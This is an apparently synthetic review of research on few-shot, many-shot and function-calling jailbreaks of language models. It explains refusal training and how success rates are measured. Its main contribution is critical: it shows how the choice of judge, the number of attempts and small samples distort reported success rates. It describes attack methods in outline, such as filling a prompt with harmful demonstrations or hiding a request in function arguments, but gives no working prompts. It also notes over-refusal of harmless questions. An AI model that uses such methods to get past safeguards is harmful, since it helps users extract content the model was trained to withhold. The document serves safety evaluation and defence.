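# Few-shot and function-based jailbreaks of language models: how well they work and what stops them

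## Refusals, examples in prompts, and function calls

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. Companies that build these models train them further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with violence or computer crime. A model trained this way is called an aligned model. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

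Two families of jailbreak exploit features that are useful for ordinary work. In the first, the attacker fills the prompt with example requests, each paired with the kind of answer the attacker wants, and puts the real request at the end. Each pair is called a demonstration, or shot. A few-shot attack uses up to about twenty demonstrations, and a many-shot attack uses dozens or hundreds. The second family exploits function calling, an interface in which the model fills in a function's inputs instead of replying in prose.

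Few-shot attacks date from 2023, when prompts had little room for more examples. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the context window in early 2023 held about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of a long essay. By April 2024, when Anthropic published that study, some models accepted a million tokens or more, and hundreds of demonstrations fitted into a single prompt. Studies of function calls began to circulate the same year. One of them, *The Dark Side of Function Calling* by Wu, Gao and colleagues, appeared at a computational linguistics conference in January 2025. The models in this early work are now old. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, among others. By August 2026, Anthropic had retired even Claude Opus 4.1, a later model than any of these, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

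### How a model learns to refuse

OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) divide the process into two stages in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. To produce those answers for o1 and o3, OpenAI gave a model a safety-related request, the written policy for that kind of request, and an instruction to consult the policy. OpenAI recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and a second model filtered out unsafe answers. Each training example paired the recorded reasoning and answer with the request without the policy, so the model learned to behave as if it had the policy in front of it.

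The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. For o3 and its predecessors, the grade on a safety-related request depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused.

Yuan and colleagues call the result brittle. They asked o3 the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two wordings. The model refused the wording that sounded more like a request for dangerous instructions and answered the other in full. They argue that this kind of training focuses on when to refuse, based on the apparent intent of the request, and neglects what makes an answer unsafe.

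For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed how it graded answers. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, while a polite refusal that points to safe alternatives can still get a substantial reward. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model with the new training was safer on requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other on openly malicious ones. A recent model may therefore give a general answer to a request that an older one would have refused outright.

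Under either scheme, the model learns from a finite set of cases and has to generalize to the rest. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that "no training process can cover everything", and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### What a refusal leaves in place

Refusal training teaches a model a way of responding but does not delete what it learned earlier, in a much larger round of training on general text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this on a small scale in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT2-medium, a small and by then dated model, on pairs of preferred and dispreferred text until it produced less toxic language. They found that the earlier capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and they could restore the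 model's old behaviour with a simple method. The study is best taken as an early illustration, because toxic language in a small model is quite different from refusal in a modern assistant.

Research on actual refusals supports the same conclusion. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that in 13 open chat models, intervening on one internal pattern of activity could switch refusal off or on, with little effect on the models' other abilities. In response to a harmless question about the health benefits of yoga, the unaltered model listed several. With refusal switched on, the same model declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous, although its knowledge of yoga had not changed.

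The "single direction" of that title has since turned out to be too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct internal direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks that the model cannot do or that the user has not specified properly. Yet pushing the model along any of these directions has much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones (over-refusal).

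Researchers have also distinguished a model's refusal of a request from its internal detection of harm. Zhao and colleagues, in 2025 work reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), found a separate internal signal for each, and showed that the harm signal can persist under a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar gap in three code-writing models after further training on harmful examples had largely destroyed their refusals. Although the models overwhelmingly complied, a simple classifier reading their internal activity could still tell 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. It scored above 0.97 in the later layers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows only that the information is present in the models' activity, and the experimenters had altered the models' weights, which no prompt can do. Still, the result is hard to reconcile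 with the idea that a model that complies has failed to detect the harm.

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with text on dual-use biology. The resulting models kept their general abilities, did poorly on tests that stand in for knowledge of biological threats, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to undo the safeguard. A jailbreak can extract far less from such a model than from one that has only been trained to refuse, because the second model still has the knowledge.

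### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, if a prompt lists "bread: pain", "house: maison" and "sea: mer", then ends with "dog:", a capable model will continue with "chien" without any mention of French or translation in the prompt.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) use a purer test of the same ability. Each example is a row of 16 ones and zeros followed by a row of 16 words, each "evens" or "odds". The prompt contains no instructions, so a model that continues the pattern correctly must have learned the rule from the examples. Models do better with more examples, up to a point. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt first appeared in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and it helps with summaries,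 arithmetic and newly invented tasks. Researchers don't yet fully understand how it works. Anthropic regards many-shot jailbreaking as a special case in which the model continues a pattern of an assistant answering harmful questions.

### Who speaks in a chat prompt

A language model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each message begins and which role it belongs to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, defines the roles by source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds an application on the model, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's own output, and tool messages carry the output of other programs. The details vary by company. For example, developers write the system messages in Anthropic's developer interface,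 as documented in *Using the Messages API*.

Models learn to treat the roles differently because each role contains different material during training. As Ackerman and Panickssery explain, system messages are authoritative, and the training examples show the model obeying them. User and tool messages can contain anything, including typos, insults and harmful requests. Assistant messages usually show the model being helpful while staying within its limits. An invented assistant message that answers a harmful question doesn't fit this pattern.

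Under the *Model Spec*, such a message should have no authority, because the document ranks instructions by source and gives none to assistant or tool messages. The model also should not let lower-ranking content, including its own previous messages, affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its production models do not yet fully meet this target.

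### An ordinary function call

A language model cannot look up today's weather by itself. Function calling lets it request the weather from another program in a four-step exchange. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, uses the weather in Paris as its example.

The developer first defines the function by giving its name (get_weather), a description of what it does and the input it needs (a location). A user then asks, "What is the weather in Paris?" Instead of replying, the model writes a call to get_weather with the location "Paris" as the argument. In the third step, which happens outside the model, the developer's application reads the argument, runs its own code and sends back the result, say 25 degrees. Finally, the model, given the question, the call and the result, replies that the weather in Paris today is 25C. OpenAI counts five steps instead of four because it lists the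 return of the result to the model separately. Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* describes much the same sequence with a question about San Francisco.

Two details of this exchange matter for jailbreaks. First, the model reads the function definition as text, which OpenAI's software inserts into the system message in a format the model was trained on. Second, the model writes the argument token by token, as it would a reply, and the only difference is the structured format, which lets a program process it. "Paris" is a single word, but arguments can be much longer. OpenAI's guide includes a function for sending email in which one argument is the whole body of the message. With Anthropic's models, too, the model chooses the function and writes its arguments when developers define their own tools, and the developer's application runs the code. Wu and colleagues asked whether a model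 refuses as reliably when writing an argument as when writing a reply.

### The adversary and the means of access

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what they can do. In these jailbreaks, the attacker is the user, who writes the prompt to get forbidden text from the model. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text where the model will read it, such as on a website, and the user is a victim.

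An adversary's options depend on how they access the model. On a chat website, a person normally controls only the user messages, and the company's software assembles everything else. They usually can't insert an assistant message that the model never wrote, or define a function. A developer interface may allow both. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages the model didn't write, and Anthropic also lets developers write earlier assistant messages. One good reason for allowing this is that Anthropic's interface keeps no memory between requests by default, so developers have to resend the whole conversation each time.

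The two kinds of access overlap. A person on a chat website can still type an imaginary dialogue into a single message, and Anthropic's 2024 description of many-shot jailbreaking puts the whole dialogue inside one prompt. The company hosting the model can strip role markers from what users type, so that the dialogue at least does not pass for real assistant messages. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a hosting company, which gives them control of the entire input and the weights.

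Anthropic, at least, has also narrowed developer access. Its models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation reject requests in which the developer has written the start of the model's reply. Since September 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it has released models that do not let developers force a function call. On several recent models, it also restricts changes to the part of a conversation that precedes the model's recorded reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this restriction is meant to prevent rivals from copying its models' abilities, and does not mention jailbreaks. A function-call result from 2024 therefore depends on the interface as well as the model, and Anthropic has since changed both.

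## What an attack success rate measures

Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack works. For *n* requests and up to *K* responses to each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define it as

ASR = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ 1[ *J*(*qᵢ*, *yᵢₜ*) = 1 for at least one *t* ≤ *K* ]

where *qᵢ* is a request, *yᵢₜ* is the model's response to it on attempt *t*, and *J* is the judge, meaning the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether a response counts as a success. The bracket adds 1 for a request if any of its responses passes and 0 if none does. A request that the model refuses 99 times and answers once therefore counts for as much as one that it answers every time.

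Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack success rate counts the goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, so researchers can raise it by allowing more tries at each goal, without improving the attack. Definitions vary. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, count the share of individual test prompts that succeed, and some papers call an attempt a "shot", so "5-shot" can mean five tries instead of five demonstrations. Under any definition, the result depends on the requests, the judge, the number of attempts and the model's settings. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different set-ups in earlier work and considered the published rates essentially incomparable.

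### The test requests

Many studies draw on AdvBench, a 2023 set of 520 harmful requests written by a language model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that works on that topic gets credit 24 times. In other sets, they found questions nobody could answer and questions that models answer without any jailbreak. For their own set of 313 requests, StrongREJECT, they checked that current models refused each one and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, which makes the model's answers easier to grade.

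HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues' test set, has 510 items, 110 of which include an image. Some of the text items come with background material, such as a profile of a person to be deceived, so that a search engine is of little use. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 of these items and 20 from AdvBench, and found answers to half of the AdvBench items and none of the HarmBench items.

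A test set can also contain harmless requests. Among 160 requests from a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about how to use dating apps successfully, filed under "adult content". Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests on the first try with no jailbreak. Those answers surely include some safety failures, but they also include responses to ordinary questions.

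### Keywords, classifiers and graded scores

The simplest judge searches a response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts it as a success if it finds none. This takes almost no compute, but because the judge checks only for those phrases, it also counts gibberish as a success.

Trained classifiers are language models fine-tuned to recognize harmful answers. HarmBench's classifier counts a response as a success if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, so code that doesn't work still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to measure a model's safeguards separately from its abilities.

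Graded scoring tries to measure how much the answer would help. In the StrongREJECT scheme, a language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and each rating, originally from 1 to 5, is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero. So does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63.

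Souly and colleagues compared these judges with five human raters, who scored 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak. The researchers treated the median human rating as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated success by 0.48 on average, while HarmBench's classifier and the graded StrongREJECT judge were each off by only about 0.01. Keyword matching also ranked the jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.85 for graded scoring.

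A later audit gives much less reason to trust trained judge models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four of them with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier got 45% right on one model's responses to plain requests.

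The two results are compatible because the audit used a harder sample. People labelled only responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already marked as successes, which excluded the obvious refusals. They rated 1,437 of the 6,642 responses as harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps this percentage with the one for the remaining responses). A judge can do well on an ordinary mix of responses and still do badly on those that another judge wrongly marked as successes. The audit doesn't show that judges are useless in general, but it does make ASR less trustworthy, because ASR counts the responses that a judge marks as successes.

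Correcting for false alarms can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful. This correction is rough because a request with several flagged responses has several chances of containing a real success. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, since on some requests almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

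Errors that differ between models cause a further problem, which Chouldechova and colleagues express in a formula. If α is the true success rate, the rate a study should expect to report is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Take two models with the same true rate of 50%. On the first model's responses, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. On the second's, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. It is right 80% of the time on both, yet the first model gets an ASR of 46% and the second 60%. A reader would conclude that the first is safer.

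In real studies, changing the judge has reversed which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

### The effect of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. All *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the probability of at least one success is

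1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, after 90 attempts and about 98% after 400. This increase comes entirely from the extra attempts, since the attack and the model are unchanged.

The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If its errors are independent, after 50 responses per request it will have counted about 39.5% of the requests as successes, even if every response was harmless.

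The formula holds for a single request, but a test set contains both easy and hard ones. If half the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but the ASR after 90 attempts is about 42% instead of 60%, and it can never pass 50%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a less extreme version of this in data on 159 HarmBench requests. Each request followed the formula, but the average rose more slowly because a few requests had a tiny chance of success. They describe the average with a power law, −log(ASR) ≈ *aK*^−*b*, though *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the fit is clean.

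Some attacks gain more from repetition than others, so their ranking can change with the number of attempts allowed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, include the number of attempts in the measure's name, as in ASR@1 or ASR@15. In one of their tests, on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but a higher rate by the fifteenth. Comparing the effectiveness of the two makes little sense without stating the number of attempts.

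Published comparisons have not always accounted for this. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 responses to each request and needed only one success, while the older one got a single response. They liken this to a medical trial that compares survival after two years on one treatment with survival after three years on another. The two numbers have to measure the same thing before error bars matter, a condition they call conceptual coherence. Each number also has to measure what it is supposed to measure, which depends on the requests and the judge.

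They also reran part of the 2023 experiment on two Llama 2 models to test whether text-generation settings mattered as much as the paper had claimed. With one response per request, the ASR stayed at around 20% under nearly all of the 49 settings. With 49 responses per request, it rose as the settings made the output more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests, but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly higher. Those small increases hardly change the average for single attempts, but they raise the ASR a great deal when a request needs only one success in 49 attempts to count.

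Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model may generate could change the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges common in earlier work. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judging errors explain this, since extra text at the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless.

A fair test of an attack therefore needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 plain requests from the 2024 comparison to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and got an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, and the requests include the question about dating apps, so 83% probably overstates how often the model did anything harmful. But the jailbreaks were tested on the same easy requests, and most scored below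 60%.

### One set of attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues examined several of these effects in one study. They ran eight attacks, including one few-shot attack, on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 AdvBench requests. They then judged the responses in three ways: with a list of refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and with the larger model Qwen3-30B, which scored responses using the StrongREJECT instructions. They counted any Qwen3-30B score above 0.5 as a success. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the three models except in the last row.

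| Attack | Keywords | Trained classifier | Graded scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Unmodified requests, 100 responses each (Llama 2 only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Low-resource languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, have little text for a model to learn from. Translation into them ranked first of the eight attacks when responses were scored by keywords and last when they were graded. The researchers read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase and no harmful information. Souly and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2024, when they tried to reproduce a claimed 43% success rate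 for Scots Gaelic on GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers.

The judges differed in more than strictness, so a reader can't simply adjust for one being stricter. The classifier counted far more successes than graded scoring did for the translation attack, but none in 150 cases for the fictional scenarios. These totals don't show which judge was right, because nobody labelled the individual responses independently.

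In a second experiment, on Vicuna alone, Nguyen and colleagues changed the budgets of two attacks and used only the graded judge. At first, rewriting the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, spread over five separate searches, and the fictional scenario scored 32% with one response. When both were allowed up to five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from that change and how much from the number of responses.

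For the last row of the table, the researchers used no jailbreak. They sent each request to Llama 2 in its original wording 100 times, at the default randomness of Ollama, a program for running open models. In the main benchmark, with one response per request, Llama 2 had scored zero on these requests under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, though some of those responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The success rate was 50% under graded scoring and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers.

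A rise from zero to about half is large even after that correction. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that training had made harmful answers improbable but not impossible. The hypothesis would fit the evidence that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, although behaviour alone cannot prove it.

The paper acknowledges several limitations. All three models are small, and two date from 2023. Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a judge in this setting, and the same model wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and helped to guide another, so the 52.7% for persuasion deserves particular caution. The whole experiment was not repeated to measure variation between runs, and the paper claims no statistical significance. The study is good evidence that the choice of judge or budget can overturn a ranking of attacks, but poor evidence about which attack is strongest or how current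 commercial models would fare.

### The uncertainty in a rate from 50 requests

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate on 50 requests may differ from the rate on other requests the study might have used. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show in simulations that textbook error bars are usually too narrow for samples this small. With 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. If an attack fails on every request, the textbook formula gives an error of zero.

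One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *r* on *N* requests, it runs between

[ *r* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 25 successes in 50 requests, this gives 37% to 63%. For none in 50, it gives 0% to 7%, so an observed zero is compatible with a true rate of one request in 15.

By this measure, the gap between 32% and 64% in Nguyen and colleagues' budget experiment probably isn't due only to which requests they used, because the intervals (21% to 46% and 50% to 76%) don't overlap. A ten-point gap between two attacks could be. Testing more requests reduces the error, but slowly. Souly and colleagues put the worst-case error for StrongREJECT's 313 requests at about five points either way, at 90% confidence, and they still advise developers not to rely on that set alone.

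These intervals assume that the requests are independent. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of AdvBench meant to remove near-duplicates, but three of its 50 requests are about making explosives and another three are about breaking into government databases. If a model responds to similar requests in the same way, 50 requests provide less information than the formula assumes. The intervals also leave out the judge's errors and the variation between runs, so they are best read as the minimum uncertainty in each rate.

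### Compliance and useful harm

A model can comply with a harmful request without helping the person who made it. HarmBench's classifier ignores this difference by design, and the people who labelled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also rated compliance, without checking whether the instructions would work. Measuring compliance is a reasonable way to test whether safeguards hold, but it is a weaker measure of danger. Graded scoring comes closer to measuring danger, but a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. The distinction hardly applies to some requests, such as one for a threatening letter, which can do harm without being technically correct.

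Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks themselves make answers worse. To test this without refusals interfering, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to have no safeguards. The jailbreaks that were best at getting aligned models to comply tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. The same pattern appeared when they wrapped harmless multiple-choice questions in the jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. Attackers in 2024 therefore often had to accept worse answers to avoid refusals.

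Jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 loses 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, averaged over 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort loses 7.7%. If attacks succeeded equally often on both models, Opus 4.6 would therefore be more dangerous, because it is more capable to begin with and loses less of its ability when jailbroken.

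## What a handful of harmful examples does

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and Wang, 2023) was the first systematic study of few-shot jailbreaks. The researchers tested GPT-4 and three small open chat models (Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B), all of which are now old. They placed one to twenty demonstrations of an assistant answering a harmful question before each request, and averaged the results over three random sets of demonstrations.

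The demonstrations did not have to be on the same subject as the request. In ordinary in-context learning, the examples show the task at hand, such as translating a word. These examples covered unrelated tasks, but in each one the assistant complied with a harmful request. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a change in the model's general level of safety.

For AdvBench, they judged responses with a list of refusal phrases and with HarmBench's classifier, and people reviewed only the cases where the two disagreed. A response that both methods misjudged therefore got no human check. For HarmBench, they used only the classifier. Each cell in the table gives the ASR on AdvBench, then the ASR on HarmBench. A dash means the demonstrations did not fit into the model's context window.

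| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% / 19% | 0% / 3% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 11% |
| 1 | 8% / 24% | 0% / 19% | 1% / 10% | 0% / 11% |
| 5 | 45% / 59% | 12% / 38% | 43% / 43% | 1% / 12% |
| 10 | 87% / 60% | 58% / 50% | 50% / 46% | 46% / 32% |
| 15 | 89% / 62% | – | 55% / 53% | 79% / 55% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% / 65% |

Five demonstrations had little effect on GPT-4, but after ten it answered nearly half the AdvBench requests. Testing with no more than five would have made it look almost immune. The small models needed fewer demonstrations, and the attack's success rate against Vicuna on HarmBench barely rose after the fifth. On three other open models, the HarmBench success rates at the largest number of demonstrations ranged from 65% to 77%.

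The HarmBench figures are better evidence that the effect carries over from one subject to another, because Wei and colleagues drew their demonstrations from AdvBench. AdvBench is so repetitive that a random draw of 20 requests has about a 62% chance of including at least one of its 24 on bomb-making. When a model is tested on AdvBench, the prompt may therefore already contain an answer to almost the same request. This overlap can't explain the whole effect, since the HarmBench rates also rise steeply, but it may account for part of GPT-4's 81%.

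### Lower figures in an earlier version

An earlier version of the same paper reported a much weaker effect. With ten demonstrations, the AdvBench rate was 64% on Vicuna, compared with 87% in the later version. On Llama 2, it was 5%, compared with 58%. The third model in the earlier version, Falcon-7B, reached 97% after one demonstration, but it had already answered 47% of the requests with none.

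Both versions averaged results over three random sets of demonstrations and judged responses using refusal phrases, a language model and human review. In the earlier version, the two automatic judges disagreed in fewer than 3% of cases. Wei and colleagues changed the judge model between versions and prepared the demonstrations differently, and either change could have affected the results. The success rate on one model rose from 5% to 58% with ten examples both times, so the number of demonstrations doesn't determine the success rate on its own. That rise is as large as most of the effects in the table.

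### Tests by other groups

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EasyJailbreak*, tested the method on ten models with AdvBench requests. Their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had agreed with human labels on 93.5% of a sample of 400 responses. The ASR was 51% on Vicuna-7B, 36% on Qwen-7B, 1% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2 7B. These figures are close to Wei and colleagues' results for five demonstrations, except on Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues took their settings from the original papers but do not state how many demonstrations they used, so the 1% on GPT-4 may be the result of having used only a few.

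Nguyen and colleagues included this attack in a comparison of eight, using twenty demonstrations and one response per request. Its success rate was 0% on Llama 2 under all three of their judges, and no more than 2% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, the keyword judge counted fewer successes with the demonstrations (2%) than without them (8%).

Vicuna was the only model on which the demonstrations seemed to help the attacker. Under graded scoring, the ASR was 44% with demonstrations and 24% for unmodified requests, a difference of ten requests out of 50. The 95% Wilson intervals overlap (31% to 58% with demonstrations, 14% to 37% without). Keyword matching showed a smaller rise, from 30% to 40%, and the trained classifier gave 4% in both cases. The demonstrations probably had some effect on Vicuna, but these results alone would not establish that.

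### Whether the later results refute the original

Going by the original table, twenty demonstrations should have been more than enough. But the later study by Nguyen and colleagues is a poor replication, and they say they did not intend to reproduce published scores. They didn't test GPT-4, so they didn't check the most striking number in the original. Qwen3-8B is also much newer than the Qwen-7B that Wei and colleagues attacked, and it may be more resistant because it was trained better.

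That leaves Vicuna and Llama 2, which both studies tested. Nguyen and colleagues set a context length of 2,048 tokens for these models, so the models may never have received all twenty demonstrations. Wei and colleagues had 4,096 tokens, which fit fifteen demonstrations but not twenty for Vicuna, and only ten for Llama 2 because its system message was very long. Their demonstrations must therefore have averaged very roughly 200 to 270 tokens each. At that length, only seven to ten would fit in the later study's 2,048 tokens. For all twenty to fit, each would have had to be shorter than about 100 tokens, or some 75 words.

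If the software cut off part of the prompt, it is fairer to compare the later results with the original ones for five or ten demonstrations. On Vicuna, the later study's 44% by graded scoring nearly matches the original 45% with five demonstrations. The match is partly a coincidence, because the baselines were so different. Unmodified AdvBench requests succeeded 1% of the time in the original study and 24% in the later one, or 30% by keyword matching. Those runs used no demonstrations, so the two set-ups must have differed in some other way, such as the choice of requests, the system message or the randomness of the output.

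A shorter context is a less convincing explanation for Llama 2. Even at five demonstrations, the later version of Wei and colleagues' paper reports a 12% success rate. If that were the true rate in Nguyen and colleagues' test, the chance of no successes in 50 independent requests would be about 0.2%. The earlier version, however, reports 0% at five demonstrations and 5% at ten, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' result well. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also reported almost no success with plain demonstrations on Llama 2. With optimised few-shot prompts, it reported rates above 80%, and mostly above 95%, on that model and Llama-3-8B.

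The 58% for Llama 2 is therefore the least reliable number in the original study. Four research groups, including Wei and colleagues, have published near-zero results for plain demonstrations on the same model. The effect on Vicuna has replicated better, though at a lower level than the original table suggests. The published evidence on GPT-4 consists of two studies, one that found a steep rise after five demonstrations and one that reported 1% without stating how many demonstrations it used.

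### Models from 2025 and 2026

Few published studies measure few-shot attacks on recent models. The most careful is *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by Dai and Patel (2026), two researchers at Capital One. They tested four open-weight models: OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B and the older Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each of 1,404 harmful requests with two random selections of demonstrations. The judge checked only whether the model had refused, so the study measures compliance and not the usefulness of the answers. With no demonstrations, compliance ranged from 10.3% on GPT-OSS-20B to 33.8% on Llama-3.1-8B.

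Dai and Patel tested whether a prompt full of compliant answers teaches a model only that the assistant always complies. If so, helpful answers to harmless questions should weaken refusals as much as answers to harmful ones. They kept the total number of examples fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all.

On three of the models, compliance generally rose with the proportion of harmful examples, even when the prompt had only four examples in total. These differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (the weakest of the three results, on OLMo, had a *p*-value of 0.00015). But with so many responses, even a small effect can produce a tiny *p*-value, so these values are a poor guide to how much four examples change compliance. The OLMo result at four examples also disappeared when the harmless examples were questions that merely sounded risky, though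 it returned at eight. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance barely changed at any number of examples. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model to withstand long runs of harmful demonstrations.

On the three susceptible models, the examples have to show the assistant complying with something harmful. Topic and style do not explain why harmful examples have a different effect from harmless ones. Dai and Patel had a model rewrite the harmful requests as innocent ones with the same sentence structure, and these examples had the same effect as ordinary harmless conversation. Wei and colleagues had already shown that the examples need not match the subject of the request.

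On two models, harmless examples even worked against the attack. Dai and Patel fitted the equation

log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = β₀ + β₁ log(*H* + 1) + β₂ log(*B* + 1)

where *P* is the probability that the model complies, *H* is the number of harmful examples and *B* the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means that harmless examples lower compliance when the number of harmful ones stays the same. It was −0.20 for Gemma and −0.18 for Llama. If the logarithms are natural ones, adding 31 harmless examples to a prompt that had none would cut the odds of compliance roughly in half on either model. For OLMo, β₂ was indistinguishable from zero, and for GPT-OSS-20B it was slightly positive, at 0.03.

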